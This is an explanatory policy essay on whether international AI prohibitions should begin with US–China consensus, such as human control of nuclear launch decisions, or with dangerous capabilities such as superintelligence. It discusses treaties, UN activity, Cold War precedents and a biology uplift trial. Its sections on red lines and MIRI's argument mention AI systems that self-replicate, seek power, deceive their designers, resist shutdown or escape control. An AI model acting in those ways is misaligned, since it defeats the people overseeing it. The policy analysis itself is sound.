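# Should international AI prohibitions begin with existing great-power consensus or with the most dangerous capabilities?

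## What the United States, China and the UN have agreed about AI so far

Under the proposed international prohibitions on artificial intelligence (AI), states would promise never to build, or never to use, certain AI systems. The governments, researchers and campaigners who want such rules disagree about where to begin. Some would start with limits that rival powers, above all the United States and China, already accept in principle. Their usual example is the rule that a person must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Others, including supporters of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a 2025 public appeal, would start with the capabilities they consider most dangerous, whether or not the great powers are ready to discuss them. The most ambitious of this second group want to ban the development of artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive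 tasks. The argument for starting from consensus depends partly on how much consensus there is, and the public record on that is fairly short.

In this debate, a *red line* is a prohibition on an AI use or behaviour that its supporters judge too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. States can write one into a *binding agreement*, which creates obligations under international law, or into a declaration or joint statement, which does not. *Verification* is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. *Human control* is the requirement that a person, not an AI system, makes a given decision, though states have no shared definition of it. *Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Since September 2026 the US administration has called all AI "super intelligence", or SI, so when American officials say SI, they mean AI in general, not ASI.

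### The Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons

President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. In its official summary of the meeting, the White House wrote that they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It added that both leaders stressed the need to weigh the risks of military AI in general and to develop the technology "in a prudent and responsible manner".

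Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the nuclear sentence was an important first step in addressing a long-term strategic risk. NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) supports this view by noting that China had never made such a statement before. The United States had already made a broader commitment with Britain and France in 2022. By mid-2026, all five nuclear powers recognised by the Nonproliferation Treaty, along with India and Pakistan, had issued similar statements. The Arms Control Association, in *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, calls the result a "broad but loose consensus".

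Much of the looseness comes from missing definitions. Since 2012, the US Defense Department has distinguished a human "in the loop", who must select and authorise each target, from a human "on the loop", who can stop an automated action but need not approve it. The Biden–Xi sentence contains neither phrase nor a substitute. The Arms Control Association found in July 2026 that the nuclear powers had no agreed definitions or guidelines for AI in nuclear operations and were holding no active talks on how to put the principle into practice.

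The sentence is also narrow, because it covers the decision to use a weapon and nothing that comes before it. Suppose an AI early-warning system reports incoming missiles, and another AI tool ranks the possible responses for a president who has minutes to choose. If the president then gives the order, a human has controlled the decision, even though software supplied nearly everything the president knew. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France made a broader commitment to human involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" plausibly includes early warning and decision support, and the statement with China has no equivalent. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), the security scholar Erica Lonergan also sees new and potentially destabilising risks in the spread of AI through American and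 Chinese military decision-making.

Biden and Xi signed no legal text, so either government could drop the commitment without breaking a treaty, and neither has an agreed way to inspect the other's command system. The nearest thing to law is a provision in the US defence authorization act for fiscal year 2025, which made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. The American side of the commitment has survived a change of administration. In May 2026 the Trump administration told the other parties to the Nonproliferation Treaty that it would keep a human in the loop "in all cases".

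### From the state visit in September 2026 to Shenzhen

The Biden administration held one round of AI talks with China, in Geneva in May 2024. Under President Donald Trump, the two governments returned to the subject largely through trade diplomacy. In May 2026, they agreed at a summit in Beijing to hold new AI safety talks, as Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, and China's Commerce Ministry announced that the two sides had held a first AI dialogue within their economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

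Xi's state visit to Washington later that month produced a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two governments' official texts together, and they nearly match. The White House named the forum the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and promised the next exchange "by November 2026". China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and put the next exchange "in November 2026". A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson told reporters that China respected the American usage, according to Xinhua's *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026).

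The Chinese and American accounts of the leaders' conversation differed. As Lonergan points out, the Chinese readout included the statement that "AI must be kept under human control". The passages she quotes from the American fact sheet cover only the dialogue and the incident channel.

Neither arrangement forbids anything. Lonergan classes both as *confidence-building measures*, which are voluntary, non-binding steps, such as hotlines or notifications, that make rivals more transparent to each other. They have no enforcement or verification, and Lonergan judges that they would not restrain AI innovation in either country or shift the balance of AI power between the two.

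The incident channel was also unfinished when the leaders announced it. Two months later, the governments had still not said publicly who would staff it, which incidents would qualify, or how a government should respond to an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article also cites commentator Christopher LaRoche's warning that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

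Chinese negotiators apparently wanted to fill these gaps at the November session. People close to them described three aims in Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster. The governments should agree on how to classify and grade AI risks; settle what to report, how quickly, and what happens if a side fails to report; and bring more countries into the discussion. Consequences for failing to report would go beyond a normal confidence-building measure. Treasury Secretary Bessent had a different emphasis in a speech on 10 November, which ChinaTechNews.com covered in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology".

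Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi urged both countries to communicate more about AI safety risks and to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Trump told NBC that both leaders favoured at least minimal guardrails but had not discussed what these would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026).

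A day later, Treasury Secretary Bessent described the understanding much more specifically in a CNBC interview, which Reuters reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". These versions do not quite match, since a rule about *any* military decision would cover the targeting of a single drone, while a rule about major operations might not. Being "involved" is also weaker than being in control, since an officer who watches a screen is involved.

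Beijing has not publicly confirmed Bessent's version. The Xinhua readout does not mention military decisions, the Reuters report includes no Chinese comment, and no Chinese statement endorsing the American account has since come to light. This lack of confirmation is not a denial, and the claim is compatible with what China has long said about weapons. Perhaps Xi affirmed human control in general terms and Bessent added the military application, or the leaders may have discussed the matter and China chose to leave it out. Either way, the evidence for a bilateral limit on military AI beyond nuclear weapons is one side's description in a television interview. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that by 28 November neither government had explained how the limit would work.

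It is unclear whether the promised November session of the AI dialogue took place. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a separate date for it. A week later, after the Shenzhen summit, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still had a caption giving November as the planned date. No public report of a session had appeared by early December. American officials may count the Shenzhen meeting as the session, because Bessent had said beforehand that the meeting would advance the dialogue. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

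### The official positions of the two governments

In a December 2021 position paper on military AI, China warned of "strategic miscalculation" and "escalation of conflicts", in passages quoted by Lonergan. It also asked major powers to develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible" manner. The same phrase appeared three years later in the Biden–Xi readout, so China probably influenced the wording of the general sentence in that readout. In a November 2025 white paper, the Chinese government added that humans must bear "the ultimate responsibility" and that relevant weapons systems must be under human control, according to the Arms Control Association. These are separate requirements, because a commander may be held responsible for an attack that a machine began.

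China favours governing AI through the UN. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative supported discussing, within the UN framework, an international body to govern AI. This approach serves China's interests as well as safety, because China would have a larger role in a universal forum than under rules written by the United States and its allies. But favouring the UN does not mean supporting a slowdown in frontier AI. When Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for one in September 2026, the Chinese leadership and state-backed media dismissed the warnings as fearmongering designed to help the United States, according to ChinaTechNews.com. Trump called fears of extinction a conspiracy to help China.

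The United States has preferred voluntary norms. In February 2023 the State Department launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding list of good practices such as legal reviews and oversight by senior officials. More than fifty states endorsed it within two years, but China did not. The first version included a provision on human control over nuclear weapons, which the State Department dropped from the revised text of November 2023. A year later Biden secured Xi's agreement to a shorter version of that provision.

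Trump has kept the preference for voluntary measures and hardened the opposition to global ones. He told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that his country "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Later that week he agreed with Xi on the dialogue and the incident channel, but told reporters that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In Shenzhen, he again rejected global regulation on the same day that Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The Trump administration will evidently exchange warnings with Beijing, but it has shown no willingness to let an international body write rules for American developers.

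### What the UN has produced

The UN General Assembly adopted three resolutions on AI in 2024. Its resolutions are recommendations, so even unanimous ones do not bind states. The United States drafted the first, in March, on safe and trustworthy AI for sustainable development. China drafted the second, in July, on helping developing countries build AI capacity. Each country co-sponsored the other's resolution, and the White House readout from Lima mentions this co-sponsorship as a basis for further cooperation. Both resolutions passed without a vote, and neither covers military uses. In December the Assembly addressed military AI in resolution 79/239, which affirms that international law applies to it and asks states for their views.

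The Security Council can impose obligations, but on AI it has so far only held meetings. South Korea convened an open debate on AI and international security on 24 September 2025, where the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected centralised international control of AI. France convened a ministerial briefing on 23 September 2026. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) describes it as the Council's first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. Kratsios told ministers that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and China's ambassador took the opposite position.

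Interest among other states has grown quickly. In the General Assembly's 2026 annual debate, 128 of 194 speakers raised AI, up from five in 2022. Since 2025 these states have also had two new UN bodies to work through. A scientific panel assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance met for the first time in July 2026. Every member state can take part in the Dialogue's discussions, but it cannot adopt rules.

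On 24 November 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres asked the Security Council to support common baselines for frontier AI, shared methods for evaluating and verifying risks, and a multilateral framework for managing those risks under independent oversight. He also said that humans alone must decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and he repeated his call for a binding instrument on autonomous weapons, which states are discussing in separate talks. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports the speech, and Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports the one-year deadline for the framework. Member states would have to negotiate the framework, and the US government has already rejected global control of AI.

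### Which of these texts contain a prohibition

None of these agreements contains a binding prohibition, though two come close in their wording. The Biden–Xi statement implies a ban on letting a machine decide to use nuclear weapons. The General Assembly's resolution of March 2024 calls on states to refrain from using AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law, but it names no such system and leaves each state to judge its own. Bessent's account of Shenzhen would add a third if China confirmed it. All of these concern the use of AI, and no text that the United States and China have both accepted prohibits the development of any AI system, however capable.

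| Text or event | Form | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| US Political Declaration, 2023 | Voluntary practices; China has not endorsed it | None |
| General Assembly resolution, March 2024 | Recommendation | Call to refrain from uses that cannot comply with human rights law |
| General Assembly resolution, July 2024 | Recommendation | None |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | Joint affirmation by two leaders | Implied: no AI decision to use nuclear weapons |
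| General Assembly resolution 79/239, December 2024 | Recommendation | None |
| Security Council meetings, September 2025 and 2026 | Speeches | None |
| Global Dialogue, July 2026 | Discussion | None |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Confidence-building measures | None |
| Trump–Xi understanding, November 2026 | Oral account by Bessent, unconfirmed by China | No autonomous major military action |
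| Guterres's call for a framework, November 2026 | Proposal | None in force |

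## The case for starting with limits that rival powers already accept

Most arms-control analysts who want to start with nuclear weapons see a nuclear pledge as a first step toward harder agreements, not as enough to make AI safe. They argue that rivals who fear the same accident can agree to prevent it without trusting each other. The agreement then gives their officials a reason to keep meeting and pushes them to define shared terms, after which they can try to negotiate something harder. The claim that rivals can agree without trust is fairly easy to defend, but the claims about what follows depend on how one reads the Cold War.

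### From a shared fear to a harder agreement

If an American AI system malfunctioned or exceeded its instructions and interfered with China's nuclear command network, Chinese leaders might have only minutes to decide whether Washington had attacked them. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports similar warnings from Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai. Neither government would gain from a war that began this way. The Center for American Progress, another Washington think tank, argues on similar grounds that AI talks between the two countries require mutual self-interest rather than trust.

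The two governments also want the military advantages of AI, and Lonergan describes a trade-off between those advantages and the risk of escalation. Confidence-building measures suit both governments because they restrict neither side's weapons programmes, though this also limits what the measures can achieve.

Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks agreements on AI in the nuclear domain may have more potential than agreements elsewhere in AI or nuclear policy. Traditional arms control has stalled. New START, which limited American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference ended in May without a consensus document. Concern about AI, meanwhile, has created some momentum for cooperation that nuclear diplomacy could use. To the worry that AI changes too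 fast for diplomats, Perry World House replies that armed forces absorb new technology slowly, so an agreement reached now would cover military capabilities that will still be developing for years. This is plausible for nuclear command systems, but it does not apply to the companies that develop frontier AI.

The next step is to set up channels for dialogue and agree on definitions. Brookings and Tsinghua University have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security since 2019, and Sisson and Jiang both took part. According to Brookings' *glossary of artificial intelligence terms*, the two teams decided to write parallel glossaries so that each side could tell what the other meant. Their terms differ substantially. Chinese experts speak of "meaningful human control", while a Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Su, Wan and colleagues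 (2025) explain in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* that Americans who prefer "judgment" argue that nobody can supervise a weapon continuously from launch to impact. Jiang wants a shared definition because otherwise both countries could use the same words to justify different amounts of machine autonomy.

Progress has been slow. Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) reports that six years after the dialogue began, the two sides still had no mutually agreed glossary. Unofficial talks at least commit no government to anything, and some participants may later take official posts, according to *AI and International Stability* (2021) from the Center for a New American Security in Washington.

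The last step is to reach the harder agreement. In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, Messmer (2025) expects that talks among the nuclear-armed states could build confidence and lead over time to further agreements on how militaries may use AI. No such agreement has yet followed the Biden–Xi statement, so the evidence for this step has to come from other technologies.

### What the analysts propose to do next

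Su and colleagues, who work at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), doubt that states will accept blanket bans on military capabilities that promise an advantage. They look mainly to rules about behaviour and to a few narrow prohibitions. Other analysts have made overlapping proposals:

- All nuclear-armed states would adopt the pledge on human control. If a joint text proves too difficult, Messmer would accept separate national declarations.
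- Governments would work out which steps in a nuclear decision a human must control, and how to implement and verify the pledge. Breaking Defense's *To compete with China on military AI, US should set the standards*, by three CNAS analysts, suggests that Trump and Xi assign this work to their officials.
- States would ban autonomous nuclear weapon systems. Su and colleagues suggest that the ban might have to include every platform able to carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, since a government could otherwise relabel a system as conventional.
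- AI could not attack nuclear command systems on its own. Jiang proposes this as an explicit red line, and Sisson would reserve to humans the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on those systems or on strategically important infrastructure.
- The two militaries would open a hotline for AI incidents and agree on procedures for encounters between autonomous vehicles, modelled on Cold War naval rules.

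Only the proposals on autonomous nuclear weapons and autonomous attacks would add new red lines. The others would widen, clarify or support the existing pledge. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) also proposes extending the talks to conventional weapons, where an AI system might launch a cyberattack on the wrong target or drone ships from the two countries might collide.

### What Cold War history can show

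The United States tried a comprehensive agreement first. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, its delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all potentially dangerous atomic activities and inspect every country. No state could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States, then the only nuclear power, would give up its bombs after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. The Baruch Plan never took effect, and in August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

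The superpowers had more success with smaller agreements after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. In June 1963 they set up a hotline, which they later used dozens of times, according to *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026). In August they and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on the inspections that a full ban would need. In 1968 they backed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which served their common interest in keeping the bomb from other countries.

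In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which restricted dangerous manoeuvres between their navies and set up regular consultations. They signed it alongside the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) agreements, which capped missile launchers and missile defences. CNAS credits the US-Soviet hotline and the naval agreement with helping establish confidence-building measures as a formal diplomatic concept at Helsinki in 1975.

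The dates weaken the analysts' claim that easier agreements make harder ones possible, although the order of the agreements fits it. The test ban followed the hotline by only about six weeks, and governments had been negotiating over tests since 1958. The missile crisis probably contributed more to both agreements than either contributed to the other. The naval and missile talks also ran in parallel, so the fact that both agreements were signed in the same week does not show that one led to the other.

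The Baruch Plan's failure is weak evidence against ambitious proposals in general. The plan would have stopped the Soviet programme when the Americans already knew how to build a bomb, and a more modest plan with the same imbalance might have failed too.

A partial agreement can also remain partial for decades. After the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, the nuclear powers moved most of their testing underground, and the United States conducted most of its tests after the treaty. A comprehensive test ban did not open for signature until 1996, and it is still not in force.

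The Biological Weapons Convention is the clearest warning that a state can accept a ban and still break it. The convention opened for signature in 1972, after the United States had renounced biological weapons, and came into force in 1975. It was relatively easy to accept, partly because it had no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed and then secretly expanded its programme, using nominally civilian institutes as cover. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Governments later negotiated over a verification protocol, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

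The BWC shows that an easy agreement need not lead to a stronger one, but starting with a stronger one might not have worked either, since Moscow had long resisted intrusive inspections. Each side's ability to detect cheating probably explains more about these cases than the order of the agreements does. Instruments could pick up an atmospheric explosion from abroad, satellites could count missile silos, and a captain could see a ship making a dangerous turn, but outsiders could not see inside a closed Soviet laboratory. The nuclear AI pledge resembles the BWC in this respect, since Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, see no simple way to verify it.

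Soviet experience may also be a poor guide to China. Freeman and McFarland list several crises in which Beijing did not use the channels it had negotiated. Jiang Zemin refused President Bill Clinton's call for several days after American aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and China's defence minister refused a call after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in 2023. Officials below the top leadership have little authority to answer, and Chinese strategists suspect that hotlines encourage American risk-taking. One notable success came in 2020, when General Mark Milley used a defence link to reassure his Chinese counterpart that Trump would not manufacture a crisis before the election. Freeman and McFarland still favour communication and discuss a text-based link that would let a junior official acknowledge a message without having to reply. But an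 AI incident may unfold in minutes, and on this record Beijing could take days to answer.

### Biological weapons as a second starting point

An epidemic could spread to any country, including the one that started it, so AI-enabled biological weapons also seem like a subject rivals could agree on. Tsinghua CISS, the Chinese partner in the Brookings dialogue, calls misuse by non-state actors the clearest opportunity for early cooperation on AI and lists biological misuse among the logical starting points. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) adds that some of the most useful precautions, such as better physical security at biological laboratories, have to be global, with the United States and China laying the foundation.

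In one version of a ban, states would promise not to use AI to make biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention already largely covers this, because its members may not develop or produce such weapons by any means. Security Council resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, also requires states to prohibit non-state actors from making them. A new promise might draw attention to the danger, but it would add little to existing law.

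The BWC still has no verification system, although Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that the United States would lead an international effort to enforce it with an AI verification system. Trump has otherwise rejected global control of AI, but this proposal would use AI to help enforce an existing ban on biological weapons. Software might find suspicious patterns in trade records or scientific publications, but inspectors would probably still need access to laboratories.

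Under the second version, states would ban AI models that are *able* to help someone make a biological weapon. The BWC does not clearly impose this limit on frontier AI. Its central prohibition depends on whether biological agents and toxins have a peaceful justification, and a general-purpose model has many peaceful uses, including vaccine research. Governments would need to decide how much help is too much, test for it, and stop companies from releasing, and perhaps from training, models that failed. The wide agreement that biological weapons are abhorrent does not cover these measures.

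The best public experiment on how much help models give shows how difficult it would be to set the threshold. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and large language models (LLMs) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together model the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence.

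The main measure was completion of the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the LLM group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three, which was not a significant difference. The LLM group did somewhat better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding against 55.3%, and tended to get further through the intermediate steps. When the researchers pooled all the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that LLM access made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The uncertainty range was 0.74 to 2.62 times, so access may instead have made success less likely. In the DNA task, the models often supplied incorrect sequences and reagents.

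Only nine people completed the core sequence, so the trial could not rule out a moderate benefit. It also tested novices, and a trained biologist might get more from the same model. Above all, it tested models from mid-2025, which are well behind those available at the end of 2026. Its result therefore offers little reassurance about current systems.

Frontier models at the time of the trial already outperformed experts on written biology tests, yet they did not significantly help novices finish the work. A ban based on written tests might have covered those models, while one based on this trial would probably have allowed them. Negotiators would have to choose between these measures, or find a better one, before they could define what to prohibit.

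### The objection that easy agreements are empty

Critics say that governments accept these limits because they give up nothing by doing so. No president seems to want an algorithm to launch a nuclear war. Perry World House itself says governments have found that scenario "relatively easy to disavow". The pledge does not address the more likely danger of faulty AI warnings and advice. Saltini and Pan conclude that promises to keep a human in the loop provide "little more than an illusion of safety" unless there is also a limit on the risk of accidental launch.

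The illusion can do harm if it replaces action. Leaders can announce a success, and officials can then leave the difficult parts alone. In 2021, CNAS warned that a broad code of conduct for military AI might reduce momentum for deeper cooperation. Su and colleagues also report that officials from some non-nuclear states fear the principle of human control could make a *human* decision to use nuclear weapons look legitimate.

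The analysts reasonably argue that a pledge can be useful even if nobody currently wants what it forbids, because intentions can change under pressure. If one military hands decisions to faster machines, its rival may feel forced to do the same, and a rule is easier to accept before that happens. Some governments may also be less committed to human control than they sound. The commander of Russia's strategic missile forces has said that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons is "currently impractical", which leaves open the possibility of doing so later. Russia is also reportedly developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that can operate autonomously. A ban on autonomous nuclear weapons could therefore constrain a real programme, which might lead Moscow to refuse it.

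Saltini and Pan want the United States and China to keep the existing pledge and give it more substance by adding a numerical safety target, such as less than a one-in-ten-million chance of accidental launch each year. Engineers already analyse nuclear power stations this way. They list the events that could begin an accident, estimate how often each occurs, and multiply by the chance that every safeguard fails.

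Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI system raises a convincing false alarm once every ten years, and that the backup sensors, the operators and the leader each miss the error one time in a hundred. The annual risk of an accident from that kind of alarm is then 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in ten million, which would use up the whole allowance before counting any other cause. This calculation assumes that the safeguards fail independently. If the operators and the leader rely on the same AI summary, one error could mislead both, and the true risk would be much higher.

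Saltini and Pan admit that governments may be unable to estimate such risks with confidence. They argue that a failed attempt would at least show that a promise of human control was inadequate. But governments would still have to try, and two years after the Biden–Xi statement there is no public sign that Washington and Beijing have started on a shared safety target.

In a 2026 article, CNAS says that talks on military AI could at best help prevent AI from setting off a crisis and give leaders a chance to stop one from escalating into conflict. That would justify the effort even if no larger agreement followed. But the nuclear proposals cover only how armed forces use AI, and would not limit what companies may build.

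## The case for starting with the most dangerous AI capabilities

Even if every nuclear-armed state adopted and kept the pledge on human control of nuclear weapons, a company could still train an AI system that escaped its developers' control. Advocates of starting with dangerous capabilities think this is the worse outcome, because there might be no way to recover from it.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make this argument in full in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has long warned about ASI. They accept that AI could destabilise economies, start wars or help terrorists make biological weapons, but think humanity would probably survive these. They argue that building a system capable of permanently taking power from humanity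 would be a mistake with no chance of correction, and that the danger would come from the system's general abilities rather than any particular use.

MIRI also doubts that developers could make such a system safe in time. A modern model's behaviour comes from an automated training process that adjusts billions of numbers, and nobody can yet read the model's goals from those numbers or set those goals directly. Many researchers are less pessimistic than MIRI, but few dismiss the danger. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10% or more if AI came to outperform humans at every task.

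A ban on ASI is also much harder to agree on, so the greater danger of ASI does not by itself mean that diplomats should start there. In an invented example, a push for a stronger nuclear pledge has a 50% chance of success and would remove one percentage point of catastrophic risk if it succeeded. A push for an ASI ban has a 5% chance but would remove ten points. Each would then reduce risk by half a percentage point on average. People who disagree about where to start may simply estimate these numbers differently. The comparison matters only if one effort takes time or political attention away from the other.

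### The red lines that scientists agreed in Beijing

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together senior scientists from China and the West. The second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the participants proposed five limits:

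- **Replication and improvement:** no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself unless humans explicitly approve and help.
- **Power seeking:** no system should act to gain undue power or influence.
- **Weapons:** no system should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
- **Cyberattacks:** no system should be able to carry out seriously damaging attacks on its own.
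- **Deception:** no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

Three of these limits concern what a system is *able* to do, so a developer could cross them without anyone misusing the system. Such limits go well beyond a rule for armed forces. But the scientists did not propose a ban on ASI. They would allow self-improvement with human approval and assistance, so a company might comply by having an engineer sign off on research that AI systems had mostly done.

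The scientists wanted governments to register large models and training runs, and developers to show that their systems would not cross the red lines. Countries would need to pass an international audit of their AI rules to access global markets. The day after the technical discussions, participants presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). This suggests that Beijing was at least willing to discuss limits on capabilities, although the officials' enthusiasm did not commit their government to anything.

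The participants said their list was not exhaustive and promised to build on it. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) describes their meeting in Venice that September, where they turned to preventing breaches and proposed emergency preparedness agreements between national AI safety authorities. In Shanghai in July 2025, leading Chinese and international scientists again called for red lines, and also for research on AI that is safe by design, according to *Special Edition*, a newsletter issue on that month's World AI Conference. Neither meeting seems to have produced a revised list.

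### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

Two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. They urged governments to agree on red lines and have "robust enforcement mechanisms" working by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Chinese AI developer Z.ai.

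The text they signed does not name any red lines. The organisers list examples on their website but endorse none, because they want scientists and diplomats to settle the definitions. They describe red lines as "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree". CeSIA's executive director, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, made the same point at the launch, saying that if nations could not agree on what to do with AI, "they must at least agree on what AI must never do" (quoted in HOLO's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity*, 2025).

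This sounds like the argument for starting with consensus, but the examples come from both sides of the debate. Six of the ten show the range:

| Example | What states would prohibit | Support the organisers cite |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear command | Giving AI launch authority or critical command decisions | The United States and China |
| Mass surveillance | Using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance | All 193 UNESCO member states |
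| Autonomous weapons | Weapons that kill without meaningful human control | None |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Deploying AI that helps people develop them | The existing weapons conventions |
| Self-replication | Developing AI that can copy or greatly improve itself without human authorisation | Chinese and American scientists |
| Termination | Developing AI that people cannot shut down at once if they lose control of it | Guidelines from experts and civil society |

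The nuclear example starts from an existing agreement, the Biden–Xi statement, but is broader. The last two start from the danger and would restrict what companies may develop. The organisers cite no government that has accepted them. A diplomat could therefore support the Call for its nuclear pledge, and a campaigner in the hope of stopping ASI.

Some evidence also counts against the "lowest common denominator" claim. Before the UN's Global Dialogue in July 2026, governments, companies and other groups sent in more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank help with building AI capacity first, while most others put safety first, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Governments can want both computing power and red lines, but capacity-building looks easier for them to agree on. Xinhua reported that Trump told the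 General Assembly in September 2026, "we're going to encourage it, not rein it in".

By early December 2026, the Call had drawn attention but had not led to an agreement. Bengio presented it to the UN Security Council soon after the launch, and Segerie judged that almost all the Council's members favoured regulation or red lines. The organisers spoke with diplomats from more than twenty countries and held six workshops. At each one, participants independently raised the same six dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and harm to children. The organisers see this as potential convergence, but people who attend a workshop on red lines probably already agree on many of the dangers, and agreeing on dangers is easier than agreeing on the wording of a ban.

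Some officials have since made similar requests. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for international red lines in September 2026 (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). Later that month, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). A prohibition on capabilities would need such testing, though testing is not itself a prohibition. It is unclear how much the Call contributed to either statement.

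The deadline will almost certainly pass without an agreement. The organisers had suggested that a General Assembly resolution or a joint ministerial statement could open the way to treaty negotiations by the end of 2026, already much less than the enforced agreement in the Call itself. No such resolution or statement has come to light. Even the framework Guterres requested in November could arrive almost a year after the Call's deadline, given the timetable in Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

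### Whether the Call was too vague

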